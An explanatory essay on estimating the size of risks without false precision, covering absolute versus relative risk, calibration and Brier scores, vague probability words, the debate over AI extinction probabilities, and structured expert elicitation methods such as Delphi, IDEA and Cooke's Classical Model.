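# From "This Raises the Risk" to "By How Much": Estimating the Size of a Risk Without False Precision

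## What is missing from the claim that something raises a risk

Risk assessment means working out which harms could follow from an activity, how likely each one is and how bad it would be. Regulators use it when they license medicines and nuclear reactors, and insurers use it to set premiums. In much public argument about risk, people show only that a factor makes a harm more likely. A claim that a factor raises or lowers a risk, with no size given, is a directional claim. A magnitude estimate puts a number or a range on the risk, or on the change in it.

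Equally strong evidence can support claims about risks of very different sizes. In October 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in the same group of carcinogens as tobacco smoking and asbestos. As WHO's *Cancer* (2015) explained, the groups rank how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer, not how much cancer it causes. Estimates from that period attributed about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide to diets high in processed meat and about 1 million to tobacco, roughly 30 times as many.

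### What a size requires

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) distinguishes a hazard, which is a source of danger, from a risk, which includes the likelihood that the danger turns into damage. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat but a small one in a liner. The paper argues that a risk analysis has to answer three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Answering them for a claim of the form "X raises the risk of Y" takes six pieces of information.

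1. The harm. "Cancer", "colorectal cancer" and "death from colorectal cancer" have different probabilities, and a factor can affect one more than another.
2. The period. A steady risk of 1% a year comes to about 10% over a decade and 63% over a century. US aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once per billion flight hours, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, convert to once in 114,155 aircraft-years.
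3. The baseline risk, meaning the probability or expected harm over that period without X.
4. The comparison. People who give up X do something else instead. A contraceptive pill looks different against an older pill than against pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of blood clots.
5. The amount of X.
6. The effect of that amount on the probability of the harm.

Published figures often supply some of these and omit others. The WHO page cites an analysis of ten studies in which each 50-gram portion of processed meat eaten daily raised the risk of colorectal cancer by about 18%. That gives the harm, the amount and the effect, but without the baseline a reader cannot work out how many extra cases to expect. One daily portion would raise a 4% risk over some period to about 4.7%, and a 0.4% risk to about 0.47%.

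### Ratios, differences and expected harm

Let p₀ stand for the baseline risk and p₁ for the risk with the factor present, over the same period. Both are absolute risks, which is to say plain probabilities of the harm. Two measures compare them:

risk ratio = p₁ / p₀

added risk = p₁ − p₀ = p₀ × (risk ratio − 1)

The last expression shows why a ratio is not yet a size: the baseline multiplies it. Suppose a factor doubles two different risks.

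| | Rare harm | Common harm |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk per year | 0.001% | 5% |
| Risk with the factor | 0.002% | 10% |
| Risk ratio | 2 | 2 |
| Added risk | 0.001 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Extra cases a year per million people | 10 | 50,000 |

"It doubles the risk" is true in both columns, and the added risk differs 5,000-fold.

Confusing the two measures has done real damage. In 1995 the British Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that a new generation of contraceptive pills doubled the risk of thrombosis, a blood clot in a vessel. Gigerenzer (2009), in *Making sense of health statistics*, went back to the numbers behind the warning: 1 woman in 7,000 on the older pill had a thrombosis, and 2 in 7,000 on the new one. Many women stopped taking the pill, and an estimated 13,000 additional abortions followed in England and Wales the next year. Gigerenzer blames the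 missing absolute figure for the panic. That is a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, but the arithmetic is not in doubt. (Even 1 in 7,000 lacks a period, and a year of use is not the same as ten.)

An added risk is also easier to interpret alongside its baseline. The handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, shows that the same is true of a risk ratio. A risk ratio of 0.75 could be a fall from 80% to 60% or from 4% to 3%. An added risk of 2 percentage points could be a rise from 58% to 60%, or from 1% to 3%, a tripling. Neither measure can always be applied to a population with a different baseline. Where the baseline is 66%, no factor can have a risk ratio above about 1.5, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Applying a reduction of 10 percentage points to a group whose risk is 7% would give a negative probability. The safest course is to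 report the absolute risks with and without the factor, so that readers can calculate either measure, but this is not the norm even in medicine. *Systematic reviews experience major limitations in reporting absolute effects* covered 202 reviews and found absolute figures for the outcome most important to patients in only 73 of them.

So far the harm has been a single event of fixed severity. When severity varies, analysts often use expected harm, which multiplies the probability of each scenario by its damage and adds up the results:

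expected harm = Σ pᵢ × dᵢ

TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives expected harm in deaths or euros per year when the probability is stated per year. If the rare harm in the table would kill 1,000 people, the doubling adds 0.01 expected deaths a year. Kaplan and Garrick disliked this measure as a definition of risk because it equates a low chance of great damage with a high chance of little damage. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths has the same expected harm as the certainty of 100 deaths, but few people would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to show the whole curve of probability against damage. Expected harm is still useful for comparing options, provided the probabilities and damages are shown next to it.

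### When true claims point in opposite directions

Most factors worth arguing about have more than one effect. Liu and Wellman (2013), in *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, studied this formally, using diagrams in which arrows between variables carry a plus, a minus or a question mark. A plus from X to Z means that a higher X shifts the whole probability distribution of Z upwards or leaves it unchanged, whatever the values of Z's other causes. Their example is a flu shot, which makes flu less likely and a sore arm more likely. Both flu and pain reduce well-being, so one path from the shot to well-being is positive and the other is negative, and the signs alone are not enough to decide whether to have it. *From Qualitative to Quantitative Probabilistic Networks* (2013) explains that combining opposite signs always gives an ambiguous one, and that the ambiguity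 spreads to everything downstream.

Numbers settle the direction of the net effect, but it can take a lot of them. Liu and Wellman built an algorithm that adds numerical detail one variable at a time and stops as soon as the direction is clear. On thousands of randomly generated networks, it needed about 70% of the variables required for a full calculation when the links were sparse, and about 85% when they were dense. Real problems are not random networks, so these percentages will not carry over to them. Still, the result is evidence against treating direction as an easy first step before estimating size.

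The Women's Health Initiative, a US trial, gave 16,608 women past menopause either combined hormone therapy or a placebo and followed them for an average of 5.2 years. *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) reported that, per 10,000 women per year, the therapy group had 7 more coronary events, 8 more strokes, 8 more clots in the lungs and 8 more invasive breast cancers, but 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures. The net increase was 20 events, or 19 on the trial's own index, which also included endometrial cancer and deaths from other causes.

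Someone who knew only the directional claims could have argued either side. The ratios would not have helped much. The hazard ratio, which is similar to the risk ratio but accounts for when events happen, was 2.13 for clots in the lungs, 1.41 for stroke and 1.26 for breast cancer. All three meant the same 8 extra cases because the baseline risks differed. The net figure also describes the women in the trial, most of whom had started therapy long after menopause. Younger women may have a different risk profile, according to the review *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*.

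The baseline risk alone can determine whether a treatment is worth taking. Aspirin makes heart attacks less likely and serious bleeding more likely. In trials among people with no previous vascular disease, it cut heart attacks, strokes and vascular deaths from 0.57% to 0.51% a year, and raised major bleeds outside the brain from 0.07% to 0.10%. That is 6 fewer events and 3 more bleeds per 10,000 people a year, close enough that whether aspirin is worth taking depends on how bad each outcome is. Among people who already had vascular disease, it cut heart attacks, strokes and vascular deaths from 8.2% to 6.7% a year, or 150 fewer events per 10,000 people. Aspirin shifts the risks in the same directions in both groups, but guideline bodies no longer recommend it routinely for the first group, while it remains a central part of treatment after a heart attack or stroke, as *Preventing premature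 cardiovascular mortality* describes.

Ten reasons why a risk should rise can establish that it does, if each is sound and nothing pulls the other way, but not that the rise is large. Suppose each reason corresponds to an independent factor that raises the risk by 2%. Together they multiply it by 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22. On a baseline of 0.001% a year, that adds roughly 2 chances in a million a year. One neglected factor that cuts the risk by a fifth would more than cancel all ten. The reasons on such lists are also seldom independent. Three of them may describe the same mechanism in different words, which would make the true multiplier even smaller. The length of a list often reflects how much effort went into looking for reasons on one side.

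### Probabilities as beliefs, and how to check them

Many of the risks people most want to estimate have happened once or twice or never, so no one can look up their probability in a table of past frequencies. Kaplan and Garrick dealt with this by distinguishing frequency, which is the result of repeated trials, from probability, which is a degree of belief whose scale is calibrated using frequency. Giving a horse a 0.632 probability of winning means being as confident that it will win as that a coupon drawn from a well-mixed basket of 1,000 will be numbered 632 or lower. Two people with different information can therefore hold different probabilities without either being mistaken. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who would have called reaching into his mailbox perfectly safe because he did not know there was a rattlesnake in it.

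An estimator who is unsure of a quantity can give a credible interval, a range that she believes contains the true value with a stated probability. For example, Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, put the baseline chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker at 0.15% a year, with a 90% credible interval from 0.02% to 1.4%. The top of this interval is 70 times the bottom, a spread of nearly two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Quoting only the 0.15% would be false precision, because it would suggest a more exact estimate than the evidence supports.

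Stating numbers also lets us find out who was wrong. A prediction that damages will rise "significantly" is hard to falsify, as Murray and colleagues point out, but a predicted tenfold rise can be checked against the yearly figures. The basic test for a set of forecasts is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 100 different events a 70% chance each, about 70 of them should occur. Experienced weather forecasters do well on this test, but *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* warns that a forecaster who announced the long-run frequency of rain every day would also pass, without helping anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

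The Brier score catches the difference. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was looking for a way to grade weather forecasts, a subject of dispute among meteorologists for more than half a century. In its common form for yes-or-no events, the score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast probability, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who always gives a 30% chance of rain averages 0.21. If a second forecaster gives 80% on a third of the days and 5% on the rest, and it rains at those rates, the average is 0.085. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the second is far more informative.

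The score barely distinguishes between forecasts of very rare harms. If the event does not happen, forecasts of 0.001% and 0.1% both score almost exactly zero, though the second is a hundred times the first. Telling the two forecasters apart would take a great many comparable forecasts or an actual disaster.

Four methods produce the numbers missing from a directional claim. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probability judgments. Reference-class estimation starts from what happened in similar past cases. Decomposition, also called Fermi estimation, splits a quantity into factors, estimates each one and recombines them. A scenario model assigns a probability or quantity to each step in a chain of events leading to the harm.

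## When a number is more precise than its evidence

All four methods can produce false precision, which means a more exact number or a narrower range than the evidence supports. An estimate is falsely precise if it rules out values that someone reasoning well from the same evidence could still defend.

Suppose a river has flooded a town in 3 of the past 30 years. If the years are independent, that record fits an annual risk from about 2% to 27% (a 95% confidence interval). A consultant who has only this record and reports a risk of 10.4% is being falsely precise, even if a thousand more years of records later show that 10.4% was right. False precision is therefore different from both inaccuracy and uncertainty. A colleague who reports "somewhere between 2% and 27%" is very uncertain but claims nothing that the record does not support.

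False precision also differs from poor calibration. If the consultant says "about one in ten" for 100 towns on different rivers and 30 of them flood, the forecasts are badly calibrated but not falsely precise. A forecaster who takes well-calibrated forecasts of 70% and randomly changes each one to 68.3% or 71.6% stays close to calibrated while adding meaningless digits.

### Digits, ranges and hidden choices

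Excess digits are the easiest form of false precision to spot. In March 2017 the US Congressional Budget Office predicted that a health care bill would reduce federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. Manski (2018) points out in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* that the office called the estimate uncertain but gave no range. The economist Alan Auerbach had written that, for similar predictions about tax changes, one could often honestly report half or twice the figure. If the same was true of the health care bill, any figure from about $170 billion to $670 billion was defensible, and the last digit of 337 carried no information.

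Ranges can also be too narrow. If an analyst's 90% credible intervals contain the truth only half the time, a calibration check with enough outcomes will show it. One common cause is counting only the errors that are easy to calculate. According to Manski, US statistical agencies occasionally measure the sampling error in their official figures, but not the other errors. A larger survey reduces sampling error, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the errors from people who refuse to answer or who answer wrongly.

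A point estimate may also hide a choice between methods. Suppose three experts put a risk at 0.01%, 1% and 30%. The arithmetic mean is about 10%, while the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) is about 0.7%. An analyst could report either one without mentioning that another respectable method gives an answer that differs by a factor of about 15. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates calculated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warned that means are misleading when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. When a reader objected online that the essay was far too confident in the geometric mean as the default, Bates agreed that there was a reasonable argument for simple means too. Rounding 1.6% to 2% would not have shown readers that the estimate depended on the choice of method.

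### Two hard cases

If a forecaster says 3.7% and would take either side of a bet at that rate, the figure is not false precision as a report of the forecaster's belief, because betting requires a single number. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 2% or 5.4% should bet as if it were 3.7%. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) make the general point in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that saying a probability is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range conveys the same expected value as stating the midpoint.

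The trouble starts when readers take 3.7% to mean that the evidence favours it over 3% or 5%. One way to find out is to ask whether the forecaster would reach 3.7% again next month, working from the same evidence and having forgotten the answer. If 2% or 6% would be just as likely, then "about 4%, but it could easily have been 2% or 6%" is a better report. It also costs almost nothing in accuracy. When the true probability is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected Brier score is worse by (p − q)², so saying 4% in place of 3.7% adds 0.000009. (Extra digits are still worth keeping inside a long calculation, where rounding at every step can add up.)

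A probability range of 0 to 1 can never be falsely precise because it rules nothing out, which also makes it usually useless for choosing between options. It is still sometimes worth reporting. Suppose a researcher sends a survey to 100 patients, 70 reply and 21 of those report a side effect. The share among all 100 is between 21% and 51%, depending on how many of the 30 who did not reply had the side effect. If nobody had replied, the range would have been 0 to 100%, and any narrower figure would have come entirely from assumptions. Manski recommends starting with what the data show under weak assumptions, then showing how much each stronger assumption narrows the range.

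In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent wanted CIA analysts to reserve the word "possible", without modifiers, for important events whose odds they could not estimate. The word would give readers no odds but might prompt some contingency planning.

### What coarser numbers lose

Analysts who worry about false precision often give vague estimates instead, which has its own drawback. Friedman and colleagues measured this drawback with data from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

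The researchers first calculated each group's Brier score on each question. Then they divided the probability scale into equal bins, moved every forecast to the midpoint of its bin and calculated the score again. Three bins stand for low, moderate and high confidence, so any forecast above 67% became 83.3%. Two bins stand for phrases such as "we assess", which convey little more than that something is probably true. Seven bins match a scale of words that US intelligence agencies have used, from "remote" to "almost certain".

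The table shows how much worse the Brier scores became on the average question, with the median question in brackets.

| Forecasters | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained, working in groups | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

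The superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, lost by far the most accuracy. Their percentage losses look enormous partly because their original scores were so close to zero that a small absolute loss was a large relative one. The medians are a better guide. Untrained people working alone lost hardly anything with seven bins. An hour of probability training and working in a team were each associated with a greater ability to make fine distinctions. Education and numeracy made almost no difference after accounting for forecasting skill.

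These results support more precision than intelligence agencies usually allow, but much less than a decimal place. On a deliberately conservative test, the average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 bins, each roughly nine percentage points wide. The volunteers seem to have sensed a similar limit, since about three-quarters of their forecasts were multiples of five.

These findings may not apply well to rare events. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed. For forecasts below about 14%, rounding into seven bins made the average Brier score 3.4% worse across all forecasters but made the median slightly better. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more, rounding improved the median by 7.5%. Many people's very low forecasts were evidently too low. But rounding hurt superforecasters most at the extremes, and Jeffrey Friedman told the US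 Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events.

But these events were rare only in that they were unlikely to happen within a few months. For risks of 1 in 1,000 or less, the Brier score barely reflects differences between forecasts, and equal-width bins are a poor test of the precision that matters. Rounding a forecast of 0.1% to the midpoint of the lowest of seven bins raises it to about 7%, which is 70 times the original estimate. A sensible scale for rare harms would have bins that differ by factors of ten, which Friedman and colleagues did not test.

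### What readers take "likely" to mean

Expressing a probability in words loses more information than rounding it, because the reader has to guess which range the writer meant. In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". The head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65%, but the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

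Kent's first remedy was a chart that gave each of 11 phrases its own odds. He and a colleague soon dropped it because the distinctions were "unjustifiably sharp" for the data they worked with. They replaced it with a five-level chart in which "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, but this never became an official standard in Kent's time. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately estimated that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this to mean the odds were favourable, as Friedman and colleagues recount.

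People agree more about what some probability phrases mean than others. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, and counted a phrase as agreed if at least 70% of answers were within 10 percentage points of the most common one. "Likely" passed, with 83% of analysts within 10 points of 70%, but "serious possibility" failed, with only 49% of answers close enough to its most common one. Of the 41 expressions tested out of context, 16 passed.

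Outside intelligence work, even "likely" can be very vague. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 19 professional avalanche forecasters gave it probabilities from 8% to 64%. Their average was about 48%, close to the 50% average among the people who use the forecasts, so comparing only the averages would have hidden this spread. Official definitions also differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 60–90% for NATO and 66–100% for the UN's climate panel.

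When a small risk is described in words, readers' estimates can be far too high. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 patients taking statins. Those told that a side effect was "rare" put its probability at 18% on average, compared with 2.1% for those given the equivalent number. A writer who leaves out a figure for fear of false precision may leave readers with an estimate nearly nine times as high as the one they would have formed from the number.

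### The argument for giving no number

Some people argue that certain risks should get no probability, in words or figures. Keynes wrote of some uncertain matters, "We simply do not know." In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue against basing policy on probability estimates of human extinction caused by AI. They do not object in principle to probabilities for unique events, or to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise.

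The usual reply is that the decision will imply a probability anyway. Friedman and colleagues argue that nobody can logically support a high-stakes decision without believing it is likely enough to succeed that its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Suppose a $1 billion precaution would certainly prevent a $1 trillion loss. By that standard, turning it down makes sense only if the chance of the loss is below 0.1%, so a refusal implies an upper limit on the estimated risk, though not an exact figure. This reply is stronger against some of Narayanan and Kapoor's premises than others.

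**Governments must justify their probabilities.** A state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons, not just a number. Anyone told that there was an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years would ask for the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. That is a defensible view about who should bear the consequences of mistakes, but it raises the probability threshold for government action without removing it. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* makes a similar point about regulators who must declare things safe or unsafe, because "safe" already implies some acceptable level of certainty. Narayanan and Kapoor have a rough threshold themselves. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called a 15% chance of AI doom techno-optimistic, they replied that 15% was about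 a thousand times too high to count as techno-optimistic, which implies a limit of around 0.015%.

**There are no similar past cases.** Insurers can look at accidents among similar drivers, but Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for extinction by AI. They argue that animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that this is a matter of degree, and Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that others consider every event unique in some way. The lack of precedent is a good reason to give a very wide range, but it no more justifies treating the risk as negligible than treating it as high.

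**Forecasters have no reliable theory of technological progress and governance.** For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and use physics to estimate the damage. Forecasters should also allow for the chance that their model is wrong. No model can calculate that chance, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the final figure is bound to be a guess. This seems right, but an official who ignores the model because it may be wrong is also guessing how much the part it leaves out matters.

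Personal judgments of the risk of extinction from AI vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for the risk by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and a quarter of superforecasters were at or very near zero. Narayanan and Kapoor call such numbers "feelings dressed up as numbers". The spread is a strong reason not to quote any one median as the risk, but it doesn't show that the lowest estimates are the right ones to act on.

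**Nobody can check who is good at estimating the risk of human extinction.** Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that each would have to make about a trillion forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score. That assumes they answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 forecasts each are enough. Simpler checks need even fewer. If 300 unrelated events each get a 1% forecast and none of them happens, the forecasts are probably too high, since correct ones would produce that result only about 5% of the time. So overestimates of rare events can be detected, although the essay calls them "simply empirically undetectable". But no one can collect 300 comparable outcomes for human extinction,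 the case that Narayanan and Kapoor care about, so nobody can check who forecasts it well, and the same is true of an official's unstated belief that the risk is tiny.

**The estimates are probably too high.** People who worry about AI may be more likely to study it or take up forecasting, and the logarithmic score infinitely penalizes a forecast of 0% for an event that happens. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because of where they place the burden of proof. That may be fair in an argument about who has to persuade whom, but estimating the net bias requires considering reasons for error in both directions. If the estimates are too high, the natural response is to lower them, which requires a number to start from.

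Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk, and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied below the essay that if no one can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high. Another reader raised a problem that the implicit-number reply does not address. A policymaker needs to know how much a measure would change the risk, and even a perfect estimate of the total probability of extinction would not show this, because a single number does not specify which safety efforts are already factored in.

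Manski criticizes what he calls "incredible certitude", but he still wants researchers to report numbers, in the form of bounds. He argues that data alone seldom settle what a policy will do, and that researchers fill the gap with assumptions they cannot defend because the public and other scientists reward definite answers. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) insists that people cannot weigh trade-offs rigorously with words alone, such as the one between an illness and the side effects of treating it.

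Manski's work also limits the reply that every choice implies a number. A planner can choose between policies without accepting any one of the theories that fit the data, for example by picking the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. An observer could often find a probability that would have led to the same choice, but that does not mean the planner believed it.

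## Asking experts for probabilities in a structured way

When there are too few past cases to estimate the size of a risk by counting them, analysts usually rely on expert judgment. The simplest way to collect it is to survey people who know the subject and average their replies, much as US Senator Richard Lugar did with security experts in 2005. But respondents may read the same question differently, and nobody challenges their reasons. The analyst can also choose how to combine the answers after seeing them, and can't tell from the replies who is good at estimating.

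In structured elicitation, the analyst fixes the procedure beforehand to limit these problems and some well-known biases. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes several of these biases. When people find it hard to judge how probable an event is, they often answer an easier question instead, such as how readily they can recall an example. They also anchor on an initial number and adjust it too little. Experts who want a treatment to succeed tend to overestimate the chance that it will. Informal methods are still common even where a lot of money is at stake. In a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, the British body that assesses whether treatments are worth their cost, 23 used some form of expert elicitation, but only four appraisals gave specific details of the method.

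### Delphi, IDEA and the Sheffield method

In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, the experts never meet. Each gives an estimate and reasons in private, so the first person to speak cannot anchor the others. A facilitator then circulates a summary without names, so that an expert's reputation adds no weight to their argument. The experts revise their estimates, and the cycle repeats until the answers settle. The weak point is deciding when to stop. Soares and colleagues report definitions of consensus ranging from 51% to 80% agreement, and experts can drift towards the middle without learning anything. In EFSA's version, the analyst stops after a fixed number of rounds and averages the experts' probability distributions, whether or not the experts agree.

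The IDEA protocol adds a discussion to Delphi. Its name stands for its four steps. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes the steps in detail.

1. Investigate. Each expert privately gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and a percentage for how sure they are that the range contains the truth. Starting with the extremes makes experts consider evidence on both sides before they have a best estimate to anchor on. For the same reason, Hemming and colleagues advise holding back background data until this round is over. When the question is the probability of a single event, experts skip the last question, because people find it confusing to say how sure they are of a probability.
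2. Discuss. The experts see one another's estimates, compare evidence and sort out any differences in how they read the question. They do not have to agree, which reduces the risk of groupthink, where people keep their doubts to themselves for the sake of harmony.
3. Estimate. Each expert answers again in private, and can change their mind without losing face or stand firm without a public argument.
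4. Aggregate. The analyst combines the final answers with a formula, so the most forceful speaker has no extra say over the result.

This process takes time. When Murray and colleagues used IDEA to model risks from AI, many of their models had tens of quantities to estimate, each at five levels of AI capability. To avoid tiring the experts, they let them complete both rounds in their own time.

In the Sheffield method, the experts agree on one probability distribution instead of having a formula combine their answers. Each expert first works alone with a trained facilitator, which protects the initial judgments from group pressure. The group then meets, and the facilitator explores why the answers differ. If the experts still disagree, the facilitator asks how a rational, impartial observer would describe the group's views after hearing the discussion. This helps with the motivational biases,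 because people can accept a group distribution without giving up their own position. One group of clinicians used the method to estimate how long patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, would survive after a new cell therapy, because the existing trial had not followed patients for long enough. A senior or stubborn member can still sway the meeting, however, and a reader who sees only the agreed distribution cannot tell whether that happened.

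### Scoring the experts

None of these procedures requires evidence that the experts are good at estimating, and many experts are not. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, looked at 516 experts who had answered questions with known answers. Only 133 passed a basic statistical test of whether their stated uncertainty was accurate.

Roger Cooke's Classical Model uses such seed questions to decide how much weight each expert gets. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin et al., 2024) lists it as one of EFSA's three standard methods, along with Delphi and Sheffield. WHO has used it for food-borne disease. The method is mainly meant to counter overconfidence. Scoring the experts' answers also stops the analyst from relying on reputation, which is a poor guide to who estimates well.

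For every question, each expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. The 5th percentile is a value that the expert thinks has a 5% chance of being above the truth, and so on. The three values divide the possible answers into four bins, to which the expert has in effect assigned the probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Once the analyst looks up the N true answers to the seed questions, the shares that fell into each bin are s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures the gap between s and p with relative entropy, which is zero when they match and grows as they diverge:

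I(s, p) = Σ sₖ × ln(sₖ / pₖ)

If the expert's probabilities are right and the seed questions are independent, 2N × I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a variable with this distribution would be at least as large as the observed value, which is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

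With ten seed questions, typical results look like this:

| Shares in the four bins | 2N × I(s, p) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 2.98 | 0.39 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 15.01 | 0.002 |

The expert in the last row gave 90% intervals that missed six of the ten true answers, when one miss would be normal. The top row is the best result possible with ten answers, which cannot split exactly into shares of 5% and 45%.

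Small differences between good scores mean little. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) describe an expert who scores 0.83. A second expert gives the same answers except for four medians, which exactly match the true answers. The second expert scores only 0.39, because a true answer equal to the median counts in the lower bin. Hanea and Nane recommend treating any score above about 0.05 as good, and warn that the chi-squared distribution is a poor approximation with ten questions.

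An expert could do well on calibration by giving very wide intervals, so there is also an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the range that covers all the experts' percentiles and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at both ends. If rₖ is the fraction of this range that lies in bin k, then:

information = Σ pₖ × ln(pₖ / rₖ)

The analyst averages the information score over the questions. On a range from 0 to 100, an expert whose percentile estimates are 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one with narrower estimates of 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.1. Information scores vary much less than calibration scores, which can differ by a factor of 10,000 or more within one panel.

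An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, provided that the calibration score reaches a cutoff α:

weight ∝ calibration × information if calibration ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the expert with a calibration score of 0.002 has an information score of 1.1, and the expert with 0.68 has one of 0.55. Without a cutoff, the first expert would get about 0.5% of the total weight. Any cutoff between their two calibration scores would reduce that expert's weight to zero. Cooke's method needs the cutoff so that, in the long run, experts get the best score only by reporting what they really believe. The theory does not determine how high the cutoff should be, so the analyst picks the cutoff that gives the weighted average of the experts' distributions the highest combined score on the seed questions.

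### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared the two approaches in 33 studies on subjects from volcanoes to child health insurance. On the same seed questions used to set the weights, performance weights got the higher combined score in all but one study, and the score was 3.36 times as high on average (geometric mean). This is a weak test because the analyst had already chosen the cutoff to maximize the score on those questions.

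Colson and Cooke therefore repeated the comparison out of sample. They set the weights with 80% of each study's seed questions, scored the result on the other 20%, and did this for every possible split. Performance weights still scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies, but the average ratio fell from 3.36 to 1.44. Their calibration score was only about three-quarters that of equal weights, while their information score was about double, so the remaining advantage came entirely from narrower distributions. Someone who badly needs the range to contain the truth could reasonably choose equal weights.

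The update by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi covers 49 studies and shows the same pattern. Performance weights outperformed equal weights out of sample in 42 of them, with an average ratio of 1.63, but their mean calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. These tests have little power, because a study with ten seed questions leaves two for scoring, and two answers can hardly reveal an overconfident distribution. The weights can also be very unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts, eight received some weight in at least one split, and for seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100% across splits.

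Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts are just luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times to create imaginary experts, and compared these with the real ones. If luck explained all the differences, the real panel's average calibration score should have been above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was in 20. This is strong evidence that some experts are better than others. Equal weights can still be the best choice if ten or so questions are too few to identify the better experts, so Cooke and colleagues' conclusion that equal weighting is wrong doesn't follow.

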